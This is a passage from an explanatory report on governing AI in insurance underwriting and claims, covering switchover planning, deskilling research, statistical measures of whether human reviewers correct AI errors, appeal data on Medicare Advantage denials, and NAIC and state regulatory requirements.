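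The insurer should then run both processes on the same applications for a fixed period, such as six weeks. It must decide in advance which one's quote customers will receive, and the staff who work the old process shouldn't see the new one's results. When the results differ, a senior underwriter finds out why. If the old process caught something that the new one missed, the team has probably misunderstood the reason for one of the steps it removed.

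Running both is expensive. If the old process takes 40 minutes of staff time per application, 300 applications take 200 hours. Even then, the trial will miss rare problems. When an insurer finds no serious errors in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate is roughly:

3 / n

With 300 applications, that is 1%. Duct fires are much rarer, so the insurer shouldn't drop the inspections just because six weeks without them made no visible difference.

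Before the trial begins, the insurer should put in writing the end date and the standard the new process must meet. Without them, staff may run both processes indefinitely, doing the work twice and trusting the process they are used to. If the new process falls short, the insurer can extend the trial once to fix specific faults, or openly go back to the old process. Either is better than letting each team choose for itself.

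On the day of the switch, the insurer should close the old route completely. It should redirect the old mailbox, make the spreadsheet read-only, delete the old referral codes, withdraw the rules engine's permission to change a signed decision and replace the target of 12 files a day. Leaving even one of these for later can be enough for the old process to continue. If the target stays, for instance, underwriters still have a reason to sign decisions without reading the files.

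The insurer still needs a way to work when the AI fails. At the NAIC meeting, Mary Block, a Vermont regulator, compared planning for an AI agent's shutdown to planning for a key employee's disappearance. Only a named manager should be able to switch on the fallback process, and it should expire after perhaps 48 hours unless that manager renews it. Otherwise, staff who prefer the old process could use a brief outage as a reason to return to it.

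### Signs that the old process is coming back

The insurer can measure most signs of reversion from records that its systems already keep or could easily keep.

| Sign | Measure |
| --- | --- |
| Staff retype data | Hand-typed entries per application that duplicate what the software extracted |
| Old referral limits persist | Share of referrals for a reason that is not in the new routing rule |
| Staff ignore the AI | Share of reviewed applications that an underwriter decides without ever opening the AI's output |
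| Review has become a formality | Share of reviews in which the underwriter opens no original document |
| Speed targets still drive the work | Median review time in the last two days of the month, compared with the rest of the month |
| An older system reverses experts | Signed decisions that later change without an entry by a person |
| Applications bypass the new process | Quotes with no routing record |
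| The fallback has become normal | Hours the fallback was on, minus hours the AI was down |

The number of reversed decisions should be zero from the first day. The other measures need a baseline from the first month or so after the switch, when the project team is still watching closely. Given what happened in Kentucky, the insurer should keep checking them for several years and should assign the job to someone who will stay after the project team leaves.

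A change in one of these measures is a reason to check some files. More referrals to senior underwriters might mean that an old limit has returned, or that a hailstorm has damaged many roofs. Override rates are even harder to interpret alone, because they fall both when the AI improves and when reviewers stop reading the files.

### Training experts without routine cases

Even when the new process works as intended, it may make expertise harder to build. BCG argues that insurers have traditionally trained staff by giving them many cases, and that AI will take this training away. In its example, an underwriter who now reviews 200 straightforward submissions a month would instead handle 10 or 15 unusual ones.

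If a trainee needed to see 1,000 ordinary applications to learn what ordinary looks like, it would take her five months at 200 a month. At 15 a month, seeing 1,000 applications would take more than five years, and none of them would be ordinary. An underwriter who sees only exceptions may also misjudge how common a problem is. If faulty wiring turns up in one of every five files she reviews but in only one of every hundred buildings the company insures, she may start to suspect it too often.

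PwC reports something similar from its projects at life and commercial insurers, where automation often left expertise concentrated in small, experienced groups. Both firms sell advice on this problem, and neither backs its claim with measurements of insurance staff's skill. In 2025, BCG expected experts with highly specialised knowledge to become less relevant as companies codified what they knew, but in its 2026 article it predicts that expertise will become more valuable.

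The loss may be smaller than these firms suggest, because a lot of junior work teaches little. An assistant who types addresses into a policy system learns almost nothing about fire risk. PwC describes a commercial insurer that gave its underwriting assistants responsibility for more of the process after AI reduced their data entry. That could make them better underwriters sooner. Before automating routine tasks, an insurer has to find out which ones teach people something.

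### Whether experts lose skill when they use AI

Experienced staff might also get worse at working without the AI. Researchers have looked for this in medicine, where the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of it in only one study.

That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), covered four Polish clinics that introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The clinics then used the AI for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

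Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without the AI, the figure was 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, so something other than lost skill could explain the drop. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its national screening programme and the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. Later patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The doctors may also have been more rushed, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas the doctors found per examination barely changed.

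A newer study points the other way. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, but their rate afterwards did not differ significantly from the starting rate. Some of them did few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change.

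Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. Even a temporary loss could still matter to an insurer whose AI suddenly fails, because its underwriters would be in the same position as the Polish doctors.

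Neither study tested insurance staff, and spotting a growth on a moving image is quite different from reading a file. The doctors had also all learned to work without AI before the studies began, so we can learn little from the results about trainee underwriters who have used it since their first day. Those trainees are probably the greater worry.

### Practice cases and rotation

BCG and PwC both recommend simulations and rotation between roles. BCG cites nuclear plant operators, who practise on simulators because they may go years without a real emergency. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, sets out what doctors need to learn before they adopt AI and how they should maintain their competence afterwards. Experts agreed on the curriculum through a formal consensus process, which makes it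 a reasonable model for insurers but does not prove that such training works.

For underwriters, the obvious exercise is to decide closed applications without the AI. The insurer already knows what happened next, so a trainee who accepts a bakery can learn within minutes that it burned down two years later. On a live file, she might have changed jobs before finding out. But one fire doesn't prove that accepting the bakery was a mistake, so she also needs an experienced underwriter to discuss her reasoning with her. Closed files also can't show what would have happened to the businesses the insurer refused.

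The Polish study suggests that unaided work may not be enough to preserve skill. Nearly half of the examinations after the AI was introduced were unaided, yet detection still fell. Insurers are likely to give practice a far smaller share of the work. If the AI caused the fall, a few practice cases a month may do little good. Practice with quick feedback might work better than unaided work without it, but this needs testing.

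Practice cases are still worth doing because they let the insurer detect a loss of skill before it matters. Five underwriters who each decide four closed applications a month, at 40 minutes a case, would spend about 13 hours in total. If their accuracy falls over a year on cases of similar difficulty, the insurer knows its fallback process is weaker than it looks.

Rotation gives trainees more cases than practice does, but only if the insurer keeps some routine work for them. PwC describes a large life insurer that had one team for simple cases and another for complex ones. The insurer expects automation to take much of the simple work, so it is designing a new route from entry level to specialist, with simulations, rotations and AI-assisted learning. An insurer could also have trainees decide a share of the ordinary applications by hand, with an experienced underwriter checking their decisions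 before they take effect. Working in claims would also help, because an underwriter who has seen the damage from a duct fire in a bakery is less likely to skip the inspection.

A trainee who works on 100 ordinary applications a month would complete 600 in six months. At 40 minutes each, that is 400 hours of work that software could have done much faster, plus the hours an experienced underwriter spends checking it. The insurer should put this cost in the budget for the AI system, because a manager who has to pay for it from the underwriting budget will be tempted to cut it.

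## Measuring whether expert review corrects errors

Testing underwriters on closed files may not show whether they correct errors in live ones. The override rate, the share of the AI's outputs that reviewers replace, is the easiest figure for an insurer to report, but it doesn't show this either. The rate can be low because the model is good or because nobody is reading the files, and high because reviewers catch many errors or because they replace many correct decisions with wrong ones.

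### Catch rates and spoil rates

Suppose software proposes 800 denials in a month, and 48 of them are wrong. Reviewers override 32, of which 20 were wrong and 12 were right. The override rate is 4%, but two other rates are more useful:

catch rate = errors overridden / all errors = 20 / 48 ≈ 42%

spoil rate = correct denials overridden / all correct denials = 12 / 752 ≈ 1.6%

The reviewers missed 28 errors and added 12 of their own, so 40 decisions are wrong after review, compared with 48 before it. Other teams could have the same override rate and very different results:

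| Reviewers | Overrides | Errors caught | Correct denials spoiled | Wrong decisions after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The team in the example | 32 | 20 (42%) | 12 (1.6%) | 40 |
| A team that overrides only errors | 32 | 32 (67%) | 0 | 16 |
| A team that overrides at random | 32 | about 2 (4%) | about 30 (4%) | about 76 |

The total gives every error the same weight, although some errors are worse than others. The first team cut wrong denials from 48 to 28, and its 12 wrong approvals mostly cost the insurer money. With the costs from the earlier routing example, its reviews would save about $125 per case on average, even though the team missed more than half of the errors.

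### Estimating the errors that reviewers missed

A real insurer knows only that reviewers overrode 32 denials and upheld 768, not that 48 denials were wrong. It can estimate the errors among the 768 by blind re-review, in which a second expert decides a case without seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision.

Suppose the insurer picks 200 of the upheld denials at random, and 7 prove wrong. The estimated error rate is 3.5%, with a 95% interval of about 1.7% to 7.0% (by the Wilson method, which works better than the usual textbook formula when errors are rare). Across all 768 upheld denials, that is about 27 missed errors, but the true number could plausibly be from 13 to 54.

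The insurer also has experts re-review all 32 overrides, and they confirm that 20 were justified. The estimated catch rate is then 20 / (20 + 27), or 43%. Using the ends of the interval instead gives a range of 27% to 60%. At 20 minutes a file, the insurer has spent about 67 hours on the 200 upheld denials and still can't tell whether its reviewers catch a quarter of the errors or more than half.

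Sampling for longer narrows the estimates. If the insurer samples 200 cases every month and keeps finding errors at the same rate, after six months it will have found 42 errors in 1,200 cases. The interval for the error rate then shrinks to between 2.6% and 4.7%, and the interval for the catch rate to between about 36% and 50%.

The way the insurer draws the sample matters as much as its size:

- It should draw the sample at random after reviewers have signed their decisions, so that they can't take more care over the cases someone will check.
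- It should include some approvals. A second expert who knows that every file was a denial already knows the first answer.
- It should give the second expert the original pages as they stood on the day of the decision. A letter that arrived a week later may show that the patient needed the treatment, but not that the reviewer made a mistake.

The insurer may also want to sample risky cases more heavily, but it then has to weight the results. Suppose 68 of the 768 upheld denials were for inpatient rehabilitation. Experts re-review 50 of these and find 5 errors (10%), then re-review 150 of the other 700 and find 3 (2%). The unweighted error rate is 4% (8 of 200), but the weighted estimate is (68 × 10% + 700 × 2%) / 768, or 2.7%.

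When a re-review finds that a denial was wrong, the insurer has to correct it. The re-review should therefore happen within days if the patient is still waiting for the care.

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) did something close to this for *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). It took a stratified random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every file, and physicians examined the medical records in some of them. The inspector general estimated that 13% of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. The test was not fully blind, because the sample contained only denials and the reviewers therefore probably knew what the insurers had decided.

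AHIP, the insurers' trade association, called the report misleading and pointed out that insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). The approval rate shows how often insurers deny requests but doesn't measure how many of those denials were wrong. The other 5% of requests came to 1.5 million denials that year.

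### When experts disagree about the right answer

The second expert also makes mistakes, and when real errors are rare, hers can make up much of the measured error rate. If she wrongly rejects 2% of correct denials, she will report about four false errors in a sample of 200, more than half of the seven in the example. The insurer should therefore count a disagreement as an error only after a third expert has decided the case without knowing who gave which answer. The third expert should also decide a few cases on which the first two agreed, because both may have misread the same note.

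Some cases will have no agreed answer because the rule is unclear. HHS OIG ran into this problem when insurers applied their own clinical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Its physicians judged the scans medically necessary, but Medicare's guidance was not detailed enough to determine whether insurers could use such criteria. An insurer should count these cases separately. If 7 of 200 denials are clearly wrong and experts can't settle another 10, the insurer should report an error rate between 3.5% and 8.5%, and someone needs to rewrite the guideline behind those 10.

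The insurer should also measure how often its experts agree, but the simple percentage can be misleading. Suppose two experts decide the same 200 proposed denials. Both deny 180, both approve 4, and they split on the other 16. They agree on 92% of cases. But each denies 94% of the time, so two people who denied that often at random would agree on about 89%. Cohen's kappa is therefore:

(0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.29

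That kappa is low, although kappa tends to be low whenever one answer is rare. At least one of the two experts would have approved 20 of the requests, but both would have approved only four of those. If two experts can't agree on which denials are wrong, an error rate based on the opinion of either one means little.

### Other measures of review

Seeded cases are files with a known error that the insurer slips into the reviewer's queue. They are the most direct test of the catch rate, because the insurer knows the right answer in advance. To make one, a senior expert takes a closed file and adds a realistic mistake, such as a summary that reports a stroke patient's walking ability from before the stroke as her current ability. The system must block any letter or payment that results from the test.

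Thirty seeded errors a month is a lot for one team, but if reviewers catch 12, the interval for the catch rate still runs from 25% to 58%. Seeded errors also tend to be easier to catch than real ones, since someone had to think of them. Adding 30 errors to a queue of 800 that already has 48 raises the share of wrong proposals from 6% to over 9%, which may make reviewers more alert than usual. The insurer should use few seeds, vary them, and include some correct denials that look suspicious, so that a reviewer who overrides everything odd doesn't get a perfect score.

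A very short review time, such as Cigna's reported average of 1.2 seconds, can show that nobody read a file, but a longer time doesn't prove that somebody did. A reviewer who spends a minute on each of nine files and leaves the tenth open over lunch for 91 minutes has the same average as one who spends ten minutes on each of the ten. Insurers have to publish response time, which is different from review time. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest insurers took a median of about one day to answer a standard request. That figure includes time in the queue and probably reflects automation, so it can't be used to infer how long a physician spent reading.

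Escalations, where a reviewer sends a case to a second expert, are similarly ambiguous. Few escalations may mean that the cases are easy or that reviewers are afraid to look unsure. The insurer can find out by comparing how often the AI's proposals are wrong in escalated cases and in the rest. If they are wrong in 25% of escalated cases and 5% of the others, reviewers recognise the hard cases. If the two rates are the same, reviewers are escalating for some other reason, such as avoiding blame.

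A drop in complaints could mean that decisions improved or that the complaints telephone number became harder to find. Complaints come from customers who know they can complain and have the energy to do so. In a 2023 survey cited in KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), only 40% of people believed they had a legal right to take a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure.

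In underwriting, the best test of expert review is how the policies turn out, but losses take time to appear and depend heavily on chance. Suppose 2% of an insurer's small commercial customers normally have a large loss each year, and a bad review process lets that rise to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the insurer would need to follow about 3,800 policies under each process for a year, and by then it may have changed the model twice. Losses also can't show which applicants were wrongly refused, because the insurer didn't cover them.

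### What appeal statistics can and cannot show

Appeal outcomes are the most widely published evidence about denials, but the reversal rate (the share of appeals that succeed) leaves out denials that nobody appealed.

According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests to 19 insurers in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities. The marketplace figures, for plans sold on HealthCare.gov, concern bills after treatment rather than prior authorization.

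| Denials | Appealed | Appeals reversed | Reversed share of all denials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicare Advantage, all prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing facility admission, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Marketplace plans, in-network claims, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% |

The 34% comes from KFF, which reports that marketplace insurers upheld 66% of appealed denials. The counts KFF published imply that they upheld 63%, but the last column is about the same with either figure.

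To get from appeals to an error rate, an insurer has to know about the denials that nobody appealed. Let a be the share of denials that people appeal, r the share of appeals that succeed, and u the share of unappealed denials that are wrong. If every successful appeal corrected an error and every failed one was rightly refused, then:

share of denials that are wrong = ar + (1 − a)u

For Medicare Advantage in 2024, the total share of denials that were wrong is 9.3% + 0.885u, where u is the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. If u were 5%, the total would be about 14%. If it were 40%, the total would be about 45%. A blind re-review of a few hundred unappealed denials could show which total is closer, but appeal statistics cannot.

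The two methods have produced very different results. Medicare Advantage insurers overturned about 75% of the denials that people appealed in 2014–2016, whereas HHS OIG found 13% of denials wrong in its 2019 sample. The years and tests differed, but using the reversal rate as an error rate would probably have overstated errors several times over. Counting only successful appeals as a share of all denials would have given too low a rate. In 2018, appeals reversed about 86,000 of the 1.5 million prior authorization denials, or 6%, less than half the share OIG found wrong in its 2019 sample.

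Reversal rates also depend on what happens after the appeal. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The inspector general has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to look more carefully at the first appeal. In KFF's 2025 figures from the largest insurers, 67% of appeals succeeded in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans in the public programme for people on low incomes) and 43% in marketplace plans. The higher rate in Medicare Advantage doesn't mean that its insurers make the worst first decisions. The 67% also doesn't show an improvement on 80.7%, because it covers only standard requests and fewer insurers.

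A low reversal rate is no more reassuring. An insurer that repeated all its mistakes on appeal would have a rate of zero.

The insurer should read each successful appeal and record whether the reversal relied on new evidence or on documents already in the file. If the documents were already in the file, the first reviewer missed something. HHS OIG found that this was a common cause of wrong denials, with insurers asking for more documents when the records they already had were enough.

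### The alleged 90% error rate

The most quoted error rate for an insurance AI system is the 90% that plaintiffs attribute to nH Predict in their lawsuit against UnitedHealth, which denies it. The figure appears in both the original *Class Action Complaint* (2023) and the *First Amended Class Action Complaint*. The plaintiffs infer it from a reversal rate: they allege that internal appeals and federal judges reverse over 90% of denials. They plead this "upon information and belief", which means they believe it but don't claim to know it first-hand.

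The paragraph refers to 90% of "patient claim denials", without limiting this to appealed denials. But the complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, so the 90% can only be a share of appeals. The 0.2% comes from a KFF study of marketplace plans in 2021, not Medicare Advantage plans.

By the complaint's numbers, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody would have checked the other 9,980, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from about 0.2% to almost 100%.

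A reversal is also a judgment about the insurer's decision, not about the model's prediction of how long a patient will need care. To measure the model's accuracy, an expert witness would have to compare the predicted dates with the dates when patients were well enough to leave, including patients whose stays the insurer did not cut short.

Later evidence makes a reversal rate above 90% plausible. HHS OIG found that insurers reversed 97% of appealed nursing facility denials issued by naviHealth, UnitedHealth's subsidiary. For UnitedHealth's own plans the rate was 99.7%, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. These figures concern admission to a facility, while much of the lawsuit is about when a stay should end. They also don't isolate the model's effect or prove a 90% error rate. But an insurer that reverses almost every appealed denial has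 a strong reason to re-review the denials that nobody appealed.

### Comparing customer groups

A review process can have a good overall catch rate and still let through bad decisions for one group of customers. HHS OIG found that insurers denied skilled nursing care to nursing home residents 40% of the time, compared with 11% for everyone else. There may be an innocent explanation, such as some residents being able to get the care they need where they already live. The inspector general recommended that Medicare officials investigate the reasons for the difference.

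Neither the denial rate nor the error rate per denial can settle this alone. Suppose 5% of denials are wrong in both groups. Out of 1,000 requests from each, insurers would wrongly deny 20 from nursing home residents and between 5 and 6 from other patients. Reviewers would be equally accurate on the denials they see, but residents would be almost four times as likely to lose care they should have had. An insurer should report both rates, along with catch and spoil rates for each group.

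Small groups need their own samples. If a group makes up 10% of customers, a random sample of 200 will contain about 20 of its members, and one error will change the group's error rate by 5 percentage points. Even with 200 cases from each group, a difference between error rates of 3.5% and 7% could be due to chance. The insurer would need about 630 cases per group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, so it may have to pool a year of samples. If a small sample shows a large gap, the insurer still has reason to read the files.

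Appeals are a particularly bad way to compare groups, because the groups least able to appeal will seem to have the fewest wrong denials. Re-review will also miss wrong denials if the second experts share the first reviewers' assumptions about a group, such as patients with dementia. Including an expert who treats that group can help.

### Results that should trigger action

The insurer should decide in advance how it will respond to bad results, because after a bad month it is easy to find a reason to wait for another month's results. Gaube and colleagues list interventions ranging from correcting an output to halting a process or retraining the system. The right one depends on what causes the errors. The thresholds below are invented, and each insurer would have to set its own based on the harm an error could do.

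| Result | Likely cause | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The share of wrong proposals rises from 6% to 9% across most kinds of case | The model is out of date | Retrain it, and test it on recent cases before relying on it again |
| Errors cluster in one kind of case, such as inpatient rehabilitation | The model was never good at these cases | Reroute them to experts, who decide without the AI |
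| The catch rate falls below 40% while the model stays the same | Reviewers lack time, skill or freedom to disagree | Repair the review, and send reviewers fewer cases until it recovers |
| Reviewers spoil more than they correct | The model is better than the reviewers at these cases | Let these cases proceed without review where the law allows, and keep sampling them |
| Wrong denials are over twice as common in one group | The model, the criteria or the reviewers treat the group differently | Reroute the group's denials to a second expert while someone finds the cause |
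| One fault causes several severe errors, or the insurer can't tell how many it has caused | Unknown or uncontrolled | Stop the system and switch to the fallback process |

Retraining the model is a poor response to the third result, because the model hasn't changed. Retraining can also do harm if it uses reviewers' past decisions instead of re-reviewed cases, because the new model would learn to repeat the 28 wrong denials that reviewers upheld in the example.

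The confidence interval matters as well as the estimate. Suppose the insurer tolerates errors in up to 5% of upheld denials and finds 7 errors in 200 cases. The estimate of 3.5% is within the limit, but the interval reaches 7.0%. The insurer could wait for more data on minor payment disputes, but for urgent care it should treat the limit as breached until a larger sample shows otherwise.

If an insurer sets too many triggers, staff will learn to ignore them. An insurer that watches eight independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in any month, will get at least one false alarm in about a third of all months. It can require two bad months in a row before it retrains a model or changes a route, but it shouldn't wait for a second month when the harm is severe.

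Someone outside the claims department should have the power to stop the system, since claims managers will have to deal with the backlog. Stopping it protects only future customers, so the insurer also has to reopen the denials it issued while the fault was present, starting with those of patients still waiting for care.

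## Preparing evidence for a regulator or auditor

Careful measurement of expert review may not be enough to convince a regulator that the review works. The regulator didn't choose the samples, has never met the reviewers and has probably heard similar assurances from insurers with much worse systems. Good evidence lets an outsider pick any insurance claim and see what the model recommended, what the reviewer read, and why the reviewer agreed or disagreed.

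Two NAIC documents describe what US regulators want to see. The Model Bulletin of December 2023 covers how insurers should govern AI, and the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement gives examiners questions to ask about it.

### What the Model Bulletin asks for

Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence Governance For Insurers* describes a model bulletin that a state insurance department can adopt and send to the insurers it regulates. The department expects each insurer to have a written programme for the responsible use of AI. The programme should cover everything from product development to claims, including systems that the insurer buys. The insurer should form a committee with members from areas such as underwriting, claims, actuarial and legal, and senior managers and the board should be accountable for the programme. Contracts with vendors should give the insurer audit rights and require the vendor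 to cooperate with regulators' investigations.

Under the bulletin, the strength of an insurer's controls should depend partly on how much people take part in the final decision. An insurer that justifies lighter controls by saying that an adjuster makes that decision should therefore be ready to prove it.

When a state adopts the bulletin, it explains how its insurance department interprets existing laws, such as those on unfair claims settlement. The bulletin isn't a statute, and an insurer may show that it complies with those laws in some other way. A regulator could not fine an insurer merely for having no AI committee. But if the regulator found hundreds of wrongly denied claims, an insurer with no written programme would struggle to argue that they were isolated mistakes.

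Twenty-four states had adopted the bulletin by 2025, and Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus* (2026) still put the number at about 24 in March 2026. Insurers in other states also have reason to prepare, because regulators in every state can examine how an insurer handles claims.

### Where New York and Colorado demand more

New York's Department of Financial Services issued its own guidance, Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, in July 2024. It covers underwriting and pricing, not claims, and is more specific than the Model Bulletin about testing for discrimination. An insurer should first check whether its model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If so, the insurer needs a legitimate reason for using the model and must look for a less discriminatory alternative that meets the same need. It also can't rely solely on a vendor's assurance that a model doesn't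 discriminate.

Colorado has gone further and made its governance rules binding. Regulation 10-1-1 has applied to life insurers since November 2023, and the state extended it to private motor and health insurers in October 2025. The regulation covers models that use outside consumer data, such as credit information. Insurers must keep a documented governance framework and an inventory that tracks versions of each model, and report to the state on their compliance. A claims model that uses only the policy and the customer's photographs may fall outside the regulation.

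Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* says that Colorado has yet to adopt rules to implement its legislation. This may refer to the state's separate planned rules on testing for unfair discrimination, since Colorado has already adopted its governance regulation.

### An early test of claims software

Regulators examined how insurers used claims software long before the Model Bulletin. Allstate's adjusters used a program called Colossus to help value injury claims. An adjuster entered details such as the diagnosis and treatment, and the program suggested a settlement range. The insurer could tune the program using its own past settlements. If an insurer left its largest settlements out of the tuning data, later offers would be lower, even if every adjuster used the program correctly.

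In 2010, Allstate settled with regulators from many states over its use of Colossus. The press reported at the time that Allstate had agreed to pay $10 million and to oversee the software's tuning more consistently. An insurer relying on the case as a precedent should confirm these terms in the settlement agreement.

If Colossus was badly tuned, an adjuster reviewing one claim could not have detected it, because her offer would have been within the suggested range even though the range was wrong. An examiner therefore needs to know who chose the data and who approved the settings, as well as what the adjuster did.

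### The Supplement and its pilot

Examiners can add the Supplement to an existing examination or send it on its own. As PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* points out, it is not a certification, a rating system or a new law. Version 5.0 of the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, which the working group released on August 31, 2026, has four exhibits:

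- **Exhibit A** is a count of the insurer's AI systems and models in each area, such as underwriting or claims. Regulators also ask for an inventory that gives each model's use, its risk level before any controls, and its effect on consumers and finances.
- **Exhibit B** covers the insurer's AI programme. Regulators can send it as a set of narrative questions or as a checklist, on which the insurer gives the document and page number that support each answer.
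- **Exhibit C** covers individual high-risk models, including their version, developer, limitations and most recent test. The insurer must say whether each model automates a decision, suggests one or only provides information.
- **Exhibit D** covers the data behind the models. It lists 25 types, from aerial images and driving behaviour to voice analysis and social media.

The narrative version of Exhibit B contains the question most relevant to expert review. For AI that directly affects consumers, the insurer has to discuss whether a human is in the loop, whether the system handles a high volume of transactions, how the insurer finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system.

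An examiner can learn more from these answers together than from any one of them. Suppose an insurer says that an adjuster reviews all 12,000 denials its software recommends each month, and that it has cut the team from 20 adjusters to 8. If each adjuster has 110 hours a month for reviews, the average time available per denial has fallen from 11 minutes to 4.4. The examiner would then want to know what adjusters no longer do when they review a denial.

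Twelve states began piloting the Supplement in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. NAIC minutes record that some used it in examinations they had already planned, while others sent it as a separate questionnaire. Mondaq's *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* advises insurers to treat a pilot request as an early examination, because the answers may affect what regulators look at later.

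The questions also changed because of the pilot. In a summary of changes to the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, staff explained that pilot companies often received several exhibits at once, but that requests might be narrower in practice. Regulators may also accept an answer the insurer has already given another state, if it is still current. An insurer should therefore keep one dated master copy of its answers and record where the facts differ by state.

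The working group planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's national meeting of November 14 to 17, 2026, and the NAIC's *2026 Charges* (2026) page lists the group's session for November 16. Dechert's *NAIC Fall Meeting* (2026), a summary for investment firms, confirms that the national meeting took place. As of November 20, there appears to be no public report of a vote on the Supplement, so insurers should check its status with the NAIC before treating version 7.0 as final.

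### Three tests of human review

An examiner can learn very little about how well a review works just from knowing that a human is in the loop. Version 7.0 of the NAIC's AI Risk Evaluation Supplement therefore adds guidance on judging the quality of the review, especially for agentic AI. The Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) describes three tests.

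Reviewers must have real authority to reverse, change or escalate a decision, and examiners should check whether overrides happen and are recorded. An insurer can show this authority with records of overrides that took effect without a manager's approval and with the rules for reviewers' pay and performance. If validation shows that a model is right 96% of the time, about 36 of 900 recommendations should be wrong, and a record with no overrides would suggest that reviewers missed all of them.

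**Qualifications.** The reviewer must have the experience and qualifications to evaluate how the AI tool performs. This wording does not fit insurance review well. A property adjuster can judge whether the software is right about one leaking pipe without knowing how often it is right overall. A data scientist may know its overall accuracy but not how to read the policy. An insurer should show that it has both kinds of expertise and explain who is responsible for each judgment. Meeting this requirement would not satisfy a state law that requires review by a physician in a particular specialty.

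The review process must support effective oversight, and the insurer must be able to show that the process works, using measures such as override and escalation rates. Neither rate alone shows whether review corrects errors, and an examiner who treated a high override rate as a good sign could push insurers to reward unnecessary overrides. An insurer should report both rates if asked, but add its catch rate (the share of wrong AI decisions that reviewers correct) and its spoil rate (the share of correct AI decisions that reviewers make wrong).

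In August, Imsirovic of AM Best suggested a simpler kind of proof to regulators. According to the NAIC minutes, he said a company should be able to show an example in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. He also said a monitoring dashboard is weak evidence if it never leads to any change. Examples are easy to understand, but an insurer can choose its best ones, so an examiner should pick some cases herself, including some where the reviewer overrode the AI and some where the reviewer agreed with it.

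Version 7.0 pairs its questions with requests for documents, so that regulators don't have to rely on managers' answers alone. It sets no standard for how much proof is enough. Several commenters proposed formal standards of evidence, but the working group referred examiners to the NAIC's existing handbooks. Two states may therefore ask for different amounts of proof about the same model.

### What the NAIC narrowed after comment

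Insurers had objected to the project from early on. In December 2025, eight trade associations (ACLI, AHIP, APCIA, BCBSA, CAI, IRI, NAMIC and RAA) asked the NAIC to publish another draft for comment before any state started the pilot. In its own letter, ACLI (2025), which represents life insurers, asked for targeted, streamlined questions and confidential answers. Consumer advocates, by contrast, considered the NAIC's work on AI "devoid of any guidance", according to *Switching Sides* (Hilton, 2025). The American Academy of Actuaries (2025) supported a pilot followed by changes based on experience, which is roughly what happened.

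Version 6.0 drew more than 20 comment letters, and the working group accepted many of the industry's requests. In the Exhibit B checklist, the group had asked for a "detailed list of subject matter experts". In version 7.0, insurers using the checklist can name a contact, function or team instead, but the narrative version of the exhibit still includes the list.

An examiner needs to know who the reviewers are to check their qualifications or interview them. But insurers wanted to reduce duplication and administrative work, and a list of several hundred adjusters would soon be out of date. A sensible compromise would be for the insurer to name the team in its first response, then give the reviewers' names, which it needs in its logs anyway, for the claims the examiner samples.

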